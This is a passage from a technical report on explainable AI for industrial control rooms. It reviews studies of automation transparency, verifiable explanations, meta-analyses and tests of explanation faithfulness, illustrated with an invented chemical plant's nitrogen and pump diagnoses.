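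The group then tested the ship displays it had derived from its task analysis on professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted the output of a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The situations varied in traffic complexity and across four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It also cancelled out the loss of understanding that complex traffic otherwise caused.

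Navigators took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical applications. The delay may not matter when a ship will turn in six minutes, but it could use up much of the time for checking when a nitrogen diagnosis leaves the operator two minutes. One way to address this is to let operators choose how much they see, an option that *Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines.

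The navigators' task was to interpret the system. Someone who understands a planned turn can more easily notice that it is a bad one, but the gain in awareness doesn't show how often navigators would notice a bad turn.

### Nuclear crews and an automated start-up

The best evidence from control rooms comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear control room.

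The first two experiments concerned automation at the level of individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and protective functions. The transparent displays showed automatic activity beside the component concerned, and dedicated displays let crews follow controllers and programs in detail. According to the van de Merwe review, crews with these displays responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the process and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, their situation awareness improved when spoken messages gave both an equipment failure and its cause, but not when they left out the cause.

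In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold while the crew monitored it. Separate displays showed the current step, alerts, planned actions and the agent's past actions. Crews with these displays reported no better awareness and no lower workload than crews without them, and they met their goals no more often. They also detected fewer deviations in the process and verified less of the information about it.

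Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not follow the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the new displays drew attention away from the plant. This explanation is plausible. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it can't show whether crews would have done better with the agent's reasons displayed next to the pumps and valves it was operating. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to automation that works like an agent.

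The result is still an important warning for a plant buying this kind of agent, because the participants were licensed operators and the extra information made them worse at their main job. Until someone separates the two explanations, it seems safer to show an agent's actions and reasons on the process displays operators already watch. A plant that adds a separate screen for the agent should test whether operators still notice a temperature drifting elsewhere.

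### Explaining the system before the shift

Designers can also explain some of a system's reasoning in training, which takes up no space on the screen. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with psychology students who steered a simulated ship away from another vessel. An aid advised them to turn left or right and was correct 28 of the 32 times a turn was necessary. The students had learned to normally turn right and pass behind the other ship, so advice to turn left looked wrong even when it was correct.

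In an earlier study with a similar aid, students followed only 48% of its correct left-turn recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues changed the aid so that it took the collision rules into account, and told 72 new students that it did. These students followed 61%. The advice was presumably easier to accept when students knew that the aid had taken the rules into account before recommending a turn that went against them.

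The experiment had no group that used the new aid without the new instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from the change in the aid. It is also unclear whether the ships were any safer, because Pharmer and colleagues report in one place that the distance between the ships improved compared with the earlier study, and in another that it did not.

A second experiment, with 56 students, put the aid's confidence beside each recommendation for half of them. This made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice, how much they trusted it or how safely they steered. (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, likewise found no benefit from confidence information, although transparency did help.)

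However, the confidence figures that Pharmer and colleagues used were not very informative. The aid showed 65–69% confidence on the hardest problems, where it was right 59% of the time, and 75–80% on the easiest, where it was always right. A student who took the numbers at face value would have seen little reason to treat the two kinds of problem differently. The result is stronger evidence against this display than against confidence displays in general.

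### More right advice accepted, few extra errors caught

In the first ship experiment, students followed 72% of the correct turn recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had become more willing to follow the aid when it contradicted the rule, but they could barely distinguish its correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

Other experiments show a milder version of this problem. Transparency makes people accept more correct advice, but their rejection of wrong advice improves less, stays the same or gets worse. In an earlier experiment by Gegoff's group, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024), 193 participants each judged 120 recommendations about uninhabited vehicles. Some saw only the final scores, while others also saw the arithmetic behind them.

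Showing the arithmetic raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%, where a hit also required participants to judge correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. It made no significant difference to the correct rejection rate. When the aid was reliable in 90% of trials, participants who saw the arithmetic rejected 65% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 67% for those who didn't. With or without the arithmetic, participants failed to reject about a third of the wrong recommendations, even though the information needed to catch them was on the screen.

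The usual statistic can hide this. Researchers often report sensitivity, or *d′*, as a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) + *z*(correct rejection rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a new display raises the hit rate from 88% to 94% and leaves the correct rejection rate at 67%. Sensitivity rises from 1.6 to 2.0, and a supplier could truthfully report that operators had become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, even though they still caught the same proportion of errors. In their 2025 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues found that added information made participants both more sensitive to the quality of recommendations and more willing to agree with them.

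The pattern has at least two plausible explanations. The 2024 paper suggests that participants looked less closely at the arithmetic when the aid was usually right, which is a reasonable way to save effort but fails when the aid is wrong. The display may also have made mistakes hard to spot. When the aid overlooked a hazard on a vehicle's route, the graph left out the symbol for that hazard, so participants had to compare the graph with the map to notice the omission. A display that listed every hazard and marked some as "not considered" would probably make such errors easier to see.

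Whether the pattern is a safety problem depends on whether rejecting a correct diagnosis or accepting a wrong one does more harm. In the invented plant, operators accept 153 of 170 correct diagnoses and 18 of 30 wrong ones each month. If a more transparent display raises acceptance of correct diagnoses from 90% to 96% and changes nothing else, operators will accept ten more of them a month but still accept the 18 wrong ones, which are the more harmful mistakes. The display would be worth having, but it would not protect against the model's errors.

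When the system recommends reducing the reactor feed during a loss of cooling, wrongly rejecting the advice is worse than wrongly accepting it. A display that makes operators more likely to accept this advice therefore makes the plant safer, even if they get no better at spotting mistakes.

Van de Merwe and colleagues found some studies in which transparency helped operators both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones. Designers therefore have to measure the two rates separately to find out whether a particular display helps operators catch errors.

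### Whether to recommend at all

All of these displays add reasons to a verdict the system has already given. Miller argues that the verdict itself is part of the problem. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, summarises the approach he criticises as "recommend and defend". The system gives an answer and then explains why it is correct, so the operator can only react to it.

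*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative called *evaluative AI*. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The operator chooses which possibilities to examine, and the system supplies the evidence for and against each one, comparing possibilities if necessary. The operator then makes the final judgement.

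An evaluative version of the nitrogen screen would list a supply failure and a controller failure as the likely faults. Under "supply failure", it might show the evidence for that fault (the valve is open but there is no flow) and the evidence against it (the pressure gauge on the supply line reads normal). An operator who saw both would check the valve and the flow sensor before switching to the backup. A screen that displayed "main nitrogen supply has failed" followed by the reasons for that diagnosis would have no obvious place for the gauge reading.

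*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a working version that uses a measure called weight of evidence. An observation's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability if a hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. If "valve open, no flow" is 100 times as likely when the supply has failed as when it hasn't, its weight for that diagnosis is 2 in base 10. If a normal gauge reading is only a tenth as likely when the supply has failed as when it hasn't, its weight is −1. The weights of independent observations add up, so a display can draw each one as a bar pointing for or against the diagnosis.

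Two experiments compared the evaluative aid with a recommendation plus explanation, and with an explanation that left participants to draw their own conclusion. The evaluative aid led to more accurate decisions and less overreliance than the recommendation plus explanation, but slightly more disuse. This is a worthwhile trade-off for outputs where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one. Adding transparency to a recommendation tends to produce the opposite trade-off.

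Participants with the evaluative aid also focused more on its evidence than on their own background knowledge. That could be a drawback in a control room, where operators sometimes know things that no instrument records. An evaluative display probably needs to prompt operators for such knowledge, or at least clearly list the information the model lacks.

### Added information without a recommendation

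In 2025, Gegoff and colleagues tested whether people use information better when it comes without a recommendation. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without. A third of the students saw no added information, a third saw the final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw the arithmetic behind those scores.

If recommendations discourage people from thinking, added information should help most when there is no recommendation. The experiment didn't find this:

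| | With recommendations | Without recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Average time for a correct choice | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Correctly judged whether the added information was accurate | 93% | 94% |
| Effect of added information on choices | More accurate | No significant difference |

Without a recommendation, participants looked slightly harder at the information, but the gain was only one percentage point and did not improve their choices. They were also slower and less accurate. With recommendations, they did better than either they or the aid did alone. This counts against evaluative AI, which withholds the recommendation to encourage closer scrutiny.

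The experiment doesn't directly test Miller's proposal, though, because participants without a recommendation saw bars comparing the two vehicles but nothing that set out the evidence for and against each choice. Participants in both conditions also learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly and whether the information had been accurate. This probably kept them alert to mistakes, but control-room operators seldom get such quick feedback.

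The higher average could also hide worse performance on the missions where the aid was wrong. As an invented example, suppose people choose correctly 85% of the time without advice. With advice, they choose correctly on 95% of the missions where the aid is right but only 61% of those where it is wrong. Their average would be 89%, the same as in the experiment, even though wrong advice had made them much worse. An overall gain is therefore not enough to decide whether the aid should make recommendations.

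Whether the system should show evidence or recommend an action depends on the output. For the pump warning, the maintenance engineer has time to judge, so a display of the evidence for and against a failing bearing would suit this decision well, and a recommendation to replace the pump would add little. During the loss of cooling, hesitation is dangerous, so the system should recommend reducing the feed.

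The nitrogen diagnosis is harder, because the operator has two minutes and both kinds of mistake are serious. Exploring competing hypotheses would take too long, but showing only the diagnosis would make it easy to accept a wrong one. A reasonable compromise is to show the diagnosis with the strongest reading for it and the strongest reading against it. Neither the experiments on evaluative AI nor those on vehicle choice tested this combination, so a plant that adopts it should check on a simulator that operators use the contrary reading when the diagnosis is wrong.

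## Choosing a form of explanation that operators can check

A designer can explain the nitrogen diagnosis to operators with a bar chart of sensor weights, a coloured trend, a similar fault from last year, a rule or a paragraph of text. All of these can be accurate, but some are much more helpful than others for checking whether the diagnosis is right.

### How software produces each form

*Feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, a popular method, does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model scores the diagnosis "main nitrogen supply has failed" at 0.10 before it receives any current readings. The score is 0.30 given only the low tank pressure, 0.50 given only the zero nitrogen flow, and 0.90 given both.

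Each reading's contribution depends on which reading is added first. The pressure adds 0.20 if it comes first (0.30 − 0.10) and 0.40 if it comes after the flow (0.90 − 0.50), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The flow adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.50. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

An operator who sees "flow +0.50, pressure +0.30" knows which sensor matters most to the diagnosis and may check it. But a broken sensor that wrongly reported zero flow would produce the same numbers as an empty pipe. These scores describe how the model used the reading and are not evidence that the pipe is empty. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, make a similar point about medicine, where a practitioner who sees scores such as "age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08" beside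 a recommended dose can't learn from them why the dose makes clinical sense.

*Heat maps* colour the parts of an image or a time series that influenced the output most. In process plants, the order and timing of events matter as much as the values, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN. A coloured trend can show that the flow stopped two minutes before the pressure began to fall, which a bar chart would not show.

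Software finds *similar past cases* by comparing the present readings with stored events. It retrieves the closest matches, ideally with the causes that the maintenance crew confirmed. The operator can then look for differences between those events and the current situation.

To produce a *counterfactual explanation*, the software looks for a small change to the inputs that would change the output, such as "with the nitrogen valve closed, the diagnosis would have been controller failure". A *contrastive explanation* compares two answers the operator might be considering, such as why the fault is in one valve rather than another. It suits diagnosis well because the operator usually has to choose between a few likely faults.

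*Rules* list conditions, such as "if the nitrogen valve is more than 80% open and the flow is below 5%, the supply has failed". The operator can check each condition against an instrument. Software can extract rules from a complex model by training a simpler one, often a decision tree, to imitate it.

*Generated prose* comes from a language model that combines the diagnosis with plant data and background documents. Meske and colleagues recommend this approach for professionals such as nurses, and call it "Explanatory AI". They derived ten design principles from earlier theory and from fieldwork with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and illustrated the principles with mock-ups.

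Meske and colleagues want explanations to answer "Why does this make sense?" Where appropriate, they would put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm. This is risky in a control room, because a wrong diagnosis can also make sense. A fluent paragraph about falling pressure and lost nitrogen would sound just as plausible if the controller had failed. They do ask how to keep such explanations faithful to the model.

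| Form | Operator's question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which readings does this diagnosis depend on? | Looks the same whether the sensor is working or broken |
| Heat map | Where, or when, should I look? | Marks the right minutes without showing why they point to this fault |
| Similar past cases | Have we had this before, and what was it? | Matches on every recorded variable but misses a hand valve that someone left shut |
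| Counterfactual or contrastive | Why this fault and not the other one? | Uses an impossible change, or a rival fault that nobody was considering |
| Rule | Which conditions led to this? | Simplifies the model and leaves out an exception |
| Generated prose | Why does this make sense? | Makes a wrong diagnosis more convincing |

A poor explanation can also make operators distrust a correct diagnosis. The EXPLAIN guidebook reports that designers regard the model and the software explaining it as separate, but operators often don't. An operator who is shown an irrelevant past case as an explanation may therefore reject the diagnosis too.

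### When checking costs less than solving

An explanation helps people catch errors when it lets them check an answer with less effort than solving the problem afresh. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is the only way explanations help in decision-making. The paper compares this to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it may take a very long search to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, but anyone can check a finished map border by border.

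Their main example is a maze. Someone told only that a maze has a way out must either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, they can trace it, accept it if it is sound, and solve the maze themselves only when the AI has made a mistake.

The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose an operator needs *s* minutes to diagnose a fault from scratch and *c* minutes to check a suggested diagnosis, which is right with probability *p*. If the check always gives the correct verdict, an operator who checks first needs on average

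*c* + (1 − *p*)*s*

minutes, because they have to start again only when the diagnosis is wrong. This is less than *s* whenever *c* is less than *ps*. The invented plant's aid is right 85% of the time, so for a fault that takes four minutes to diagnose, any check shorter than 3.4 minutes saves time. A check of 30 seconds brings the average down to 1.1 minutes.

In practice the check has to be much shorter than 3.4 minutes, because operators can also accept the diagnosis without checking it, which takes no time. If an operator has only two minutes, finding an error after 30 seconds still leaves too little time to start again, so the explanation is more useful if it also names the next most likely fault.

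Fok and Weld compared their theory with results on 29 tasks from earlier studies. They looked for *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. It occurred in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It occurred in only three of the other 24 tasks, most of which used feature attribution. In those three, it occurred even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

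The same form of explanation may be checkable on one task but not on another. If an AI answers "Ulm" to a question about Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can quickly verify the answer. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise, the reader can't verify the classification from the highlight alone, because the rest of the review may be negative.

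Fok and Weld describe two common failures. The first is a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. For example, a system might give falling tank pressure as its reason for diagnosing a supply failure when the controller is at fault. The second is a wrong explanation for a correct answer, which may lead a person to reject the answer and forces even a careful person to solve the problem again.

In addition, a check can often confirm an AI's answer but not refute it. If a proposed route runs through a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. Similarly, an operator who discovers that a flow sensor is broken loses the reason for the diagnosis but still doesn't know whether the supply has failed.

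Recommendations to take the *best* action are even harder to verify. Fok and Weld conjecture that when an AI identifies the closest of three exits, drawing the route to that exit won't help people verify the answer much, but drawing the shortest route to each exit will. This supports showing the expected reactor temperature both with and without a recommended cut in the feed.

### Experiments on the cost of checking

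Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea on mazes. Across five experiments, 731 online workers had to find the one true exit among four in mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong, its route always ran through a wall.

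In the small and medium mazes, drawing the AI's route did not change how often people accepted its wrong answers. In the largest mazes, it made them accept wrong answers less often, even though nothing forced them to check. The difference seems to come from how much effort people save by checking the route instead of solving the maze themselves, which is little in a small maze.

The researchers then gave other participants the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"). In the medium and large mazes, these participants accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the drawn route. They did no better than people who had no explanation.

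In a small exploratory experiment, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when the reward for a correct answer rose from one cent to 50 cents.

The comparison between drawn and written routes is the most useful for a control room because both contained the same information. An operator can probably check the explanation "Nitrogen valve open, no nitrogen flow" more easily if the display highlights the valve and the flow meter on the plant diagram than if the words appear in a separate panel and the operator has to find both instruments.

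The blue route is a less realistic model for a display, because software that can detect an illegal route could reject it automatically. Plants can still use the idea by applying the same colouring to a reading that contradicts the diagnosis, or by withholding the diagnosis if the two can't both be true.

Errors are also unusually easy to spot in mazes. Every wrong route crossed a wall, which anyone could recognise without special knowledge. A wrong diagnosis, however, may agree with every reading on the screen. Even if a reading contradicted it, an operator who doesn't know how a failed controller behaves couldn't recognise the contradiction.

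### Objections to verifiability

The pattern in Fok and Weld's comparison of 29 tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because they decided for themselves, with the results already available, which explanations allowed verification. Independent judges who hadn't seen the results might have sorted some tasks differently.

Explanations may also help people who never check an individual answer. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Those who first received a general explanation of how the AI makes its predictions became better at judging their own ability, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively. This is good evidence that verification isn't the only benefit of explanations. It supports explaining the model during operator training, but it doesn't show that a general explanation helps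 someone judge one diagnosis during an alarm.

Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because a team fails it by doing even slightly worse than the AI alone. A plant whose aid only advises can't run on the AI alone, so the relevant comparison for its designers is between operators who see the explanation and operators who see only the diagnosis.

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance using outcomes, as with the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, the person should accept the AI's answer when unsure, even if it turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the person follows the judgment of whichever is more likely to be right.

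This is a fair way to judge an individual operator, because nobody should be blamed for accepting advice that every available instrument supported. But designers are comparing displays, and over many simulated faults they can see whether one display leads operators to reject more wrong diagnoses than another. The two rates suit that comparison, provided the operators had some means of detecting the faults.

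### What the pooled studies show

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies statistically, give little support to explanations as researchers have usually designed them. The best known, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). It found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, but neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence accounted for the differences between studies.

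Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn. A typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 publications included a condition with such feedback.

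Berger and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how far each combination of person and AI performed above or below the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination was 0.31 below. With both, it was 0.30 above, although the uncertainty range, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback directly, so something else about the studies may have caused the difference.

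If feedback is the cause, control rooms are at a disadvantage because operators seldom get it quickly. A simulator can reveal a fault's true cause immediately, so it would be sensible for operators to practise there with the same explanations they will see on shift, including explanations of wrong diagnoses.

More recent work mostly supports the same conclusion. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled studies with 4,589 participants and found that explanations added little to the benefit of AI advice alone. The gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so even the small average benefit may be overstated. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which tested explanations in parole decisions, still describes complementary performance as elusive. *Explainable AI improves task performance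 in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports one of the exceptions.

Haag also found that the type of explanation made no significant difference. The choice of form may still matter, because a category such as "highlighted text" includes both Einstein's birthplace and the film review, so we can't tell from a category's average whether explanations that people can check work better than those they can't. Finding out would require studies that use faults and operators from real plants and vary how much effort checking takes, as the maze experiments did.

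### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

Experiments with professionals are rare, and some measure the wrong thing for this purpose. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2025), Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues tested a heat map with 11 experts, mostly instructors at a French air traffic control school, and 10 students about to finish their training. The experts averaged 15 years of operational experience.

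In a realistic simulator, the participants looked at new routes that a genetic algorithm had generated to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Such an algorithm repeatedly alters and combines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. The plain display showed the proposed route, the instructions to give the pilots and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other display added a map of routes the algorithm had explored, with green areas where the aircraft would stay more than seven nautical miles apart and red areas where they would not.

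This heat map shows the consequences of alternatives rather than colouring influential inputs. A controller can see, for example, that turning an aircraft left instead of right would be unsafe, which makes the map close to a contrastive explanation. However, the same algorithm produces both the colours and the advice. If it has the wrong flight plan for one aircraft, the green area will be wrong too, and the controller will need the radar or the pilot to discover the error.

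Electrical recordings of brain activity indicated a slightly lower workload with the heat map for both experts and students. Participants were also more willing to use the system with the heat map, though the difference was barely statistically significant. A measure of acceptance from the same recordings showed no significant difference, and the heat map didn't change how much participants thought the tool would improve their work.

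In interviews, the experts favoured the plain display. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide important information, and participants thought it more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. The questionnaire responses had shown the opposite preference, which is a good reason not to choose a display on stated preferences alone.

Cartocci and colleagues did not measure speed, accuracy or errors, and acknowledge this as a limitation. The experiment therefore can't show whether the heat map would help a controller catch a dangerous route. Lower workload would be good if controllers found the advice easier to check, but it could also mean they checked it less.

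### Guidelines and the evidence behind them

Designers who look for general advice will find plenty. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, reviewed 146 papers, 80 of which presented an interface together with design guidelines. Some recommendations recur across many kinds of model:

- design with the people who will use the interface, in language they know
- let them explore the explanation, for example by asking "what if?"
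- show the model's uncertainty and limitations
- offer both an overview and details
- put explanations next to relevant information from the task
- adapt the explanation to the user's expertise and background

Most of this advice is sensible, and putting explanations next to task information fits the maze results well. But Cappuccio and colleagues don't count how many of the guidelines anyone has tested individually. Every paper in their review had to include a user study, and those studies measured trust most often (33 uses), followed by understandability (30). They measured task performance only 14 times, and even a study that does so may not report how often people caught wrong outputs.

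The most common explanation techniques in the review were feature importance (32 uses), counterfactuals and related examples (28), and Shapley values (27). How often a technique is used is not evidence that it helps operators.

### One diagnosis in three forms

The invented messages below explain the nitrogen diagnosis in different forms. The last uses the pressure gauge on the supply line, which is independent of the flow sensor.

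| Form | Text on the screen | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Main nitrogen supply has failed. Nitrogen flow +0.50, tank pressure +0.30." | Both readings, but not whether they justify the diagnosis |
| Generated prose | "The main nitrogen supply has most likely failed. Tank pressure has been falling steadily while the pump draws methanol, which is typical of a loss of nitrogen." | The falling pressure, which would also occur if the controller had failed |
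| Contrastive | "Supply failure, not controller failure: nitrogen valve open, no flow. Check supply-line gauge. Low: supply failure likely. Normal: look elsewhere." | Valve position, flow and gauge, with a result that would contradict the diagnosis |

The contrastive message is the easiest to check. An open valve is evidence that the controller has not failed, because a failed controller would have left it closed, and the gauge can reveal a broken flow sensor. The operator also knows before looking at the gauge which reading would mean the diagnosis is wrong, and so will find a contradictory reading harder to explain away.

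The advantage comes more from the explanation's content than from its grammatical form. A rule could list the same conditions, and a language model could write the same sentences if the designer required it to name the rival fault and an independent instrument. If asked only for a plausible account, the model might well cite the falling pressure instead.

A comparison with one rival explanation can also make operators forget other possible causes. If the pipe between the gauge and the tank were blocked, operators would see an open valve, no flow and a normal gauge reading, even though neither the supply nor the controller had failed. The message therefore includes the instruction to "look elsewhere" if the gauge is normal, rather than presenting controller failure as the only alternative.

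## Checking that the explanation matches what the model did

The contrastive message about the nitrogen supply gives operators facts they can check on their instruments, but the model may not have used those facts. Operators can't tell from their instruments whether it did, so developers have to test this before the display goes into service.

An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to the reader and *faithful* if it identifies what determined the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In a hypothetical case, a model monitors a methanol pump, and the display reads "Pump healthy: vibration normal." The operator checks the vibration trend, finds it normal and moves on. But the model hardly uses vibration. It predicts failure mainly from the running hours since the last service, because most pumps in its training data failed long after theirs. It rated this pump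 healthy mainly because a crew serviced it last week.

Everything on the screen is true of the pump, but the operator now wrongly believes that the model would warn of rising vibration. If the crew fitted a bearing badly, the vibration could climb for days without a warning. An experienced operator would have spotted the weakness in a faithful message, "Pump healthy: serviced 100 hours ago", because they know that pumps sometimes fail soon after a service.

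Faithfulness matters less when operators can check the model's conclusion against their instruments. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar argument from medicine, that a textbook explanation may help a doctor verify a correct diagnosis even if the model reached it another way. The paper responds that such explanations can encourage overtrust and hide systematic errors. The pump example shows both risks, because a reassuring output gives the operator a reason to stop checking.

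### How false reasons arise

Most explanations come from a second program that runs after the model has produced its output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that this program can reproduce the model's outputs while using different inputs from the model. Its example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those.

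Heat maps can also fail by barely changing with the answer they are meant to explain. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with one map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same. Developers who demonstrate a method only on correct answers would miss this, so they should also examine its explanations of wrong answers.

EASA's objective EXP-17 requires valid explanations without giving a way to show validity, but researchers have developed several tests that a developer can use.

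### A deletion test on the pump

The most direct test is to change an input that the explanation ranks as important and measure how far the output moves. If the output hardly moves, the input probably wasn't important. The developer then changes the other inputs one at a time for comparison.

A developer can check an explanation by removing an input it cites and seeing whether the model's output changes. This is usually called a deletion test, although most models can't run with an input missing and need a substitute value. Replacing a normal vibration reading with the average for healthy pumps would barely change the output, even if the model relied on that reading. To test a prediction that a pump is healthy, the developer should instead use readings from pumps that later failed.

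Suppose the model puts the pump's risk of failure within two weeks at 5%. The invented results might look like this:

| Rank in explanation | Input | Actual value | Substitute | New risk | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vibration | 2 mm/s | 8 mm/s | 9% | +4 |
| 2 | Bearing temperature | 60 °C | 95 °C | 11% | +6 |
| 3 | Motor current | 40 A | 48 A | 7% | +2 |
| 4 | Running time since service | 100 hours | 4,000 hours | 60% | +55 |

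An input chosen at random would move the prediction by (4 + 6 + 2 + 55) / 4, or about 17 points on average. The top-ranked input moves it by only 4, so the explanation does worse than a random choice. This result could be a fluke, so the developer should repeat the test on a few hundred outputs, including ones that turned out to be wrong.

The test can mislead when inputs duplicate each other. If two sensors measure vibration on the same bearing, the model may give the same answer after the developer changes one reading, even though it relies heavily on vibration. The developer should change both readings together.

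A harder problem is that changing one reading on its own can create an unrealistic combination. A pump that vibrates violently while its bearing stays cool may never have appeared in the training data, so the model's response to it could be arbitrary. Copying all the related readings from a real failure at once helps, but then the test can't show which of them mattered.

### Scrambling the model to test a heat map

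People tend to judge heat maps by eye, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that this can badly mislead them. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output, and redrew the heat map after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the model has learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the model learned.

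Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost unchanged maps however many layers the researchers scrambled. Two others, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should. (A gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the model's score.)

Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. Its picture still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of scrambling, but the signs, which separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it, had lost their relation to the original almost immediately. Someone comparing the pictures could easily have missed the change in signs.

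In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and retrained the model. It memorised the shuffled labels but was no more accurate than chance on new images. Even so, some maps still highlighted the parts of a handwritten digit that looked relevant. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after the model was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, a doctor could not use it to learn how the scan relates to the disease.

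The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and involves no learning. The control-room equivalent would be software that colours the steepest part of every trend. An operator watching tank pressure fall would find the coloured section convincing whether or not the model had used it. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapts the scrambling test to time series, so it can be used on sensor trends.

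The results depend partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. A supplier's results on public photographs therefore can't replace a test on the plant's own model and data. Passing also shows only that the map depends on the model, not that it highlights the right minutes.

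### Small changes and planted shortcuts

To test stability, the developer makes perhaps 100 copies of one set of readings and adds random noise, no larger than the sensors' normal error, to each. In the copies where the diagnosis and its score barely change, the explanation shouldn't change much either. If nitrogen flow ranks first in 97 copies, an operator can reasonably act on it. If first place alternates between nitrogen flow and the outdoor temperature, the ranking is mostly noise. But stability doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model, since software that always coloured the steepest part of a trend would pass easily.

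A planted shortcut is a stronger test because the developer knows what the explanation should show. Models also learn shortcuts by accident. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a pneumonia detector that worked well until researchers tried it on X-rays from elsewhere. It had been relying on traces of one X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients.

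A plant can create such a shortcut deliberately:

1. Add an irrelevant input to a copy of the training data, such as the number of the data logger, and set it to 7 for every supply failure.
2. Train a copy of the model on this data.
3. Change the logger number on new cases and confirm that the diagnosis changes with it.
4. Generate the explanations and see whether they rank the logger number first.

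If the display still reads "nitrogen valve open, no nitrogen flow", the explanation method would probably also fail to reveal a similar shortcut in the real model. Passing this test shows only that the method can detect this kind of shortcut. It might still miss one spread across twenty sensors.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

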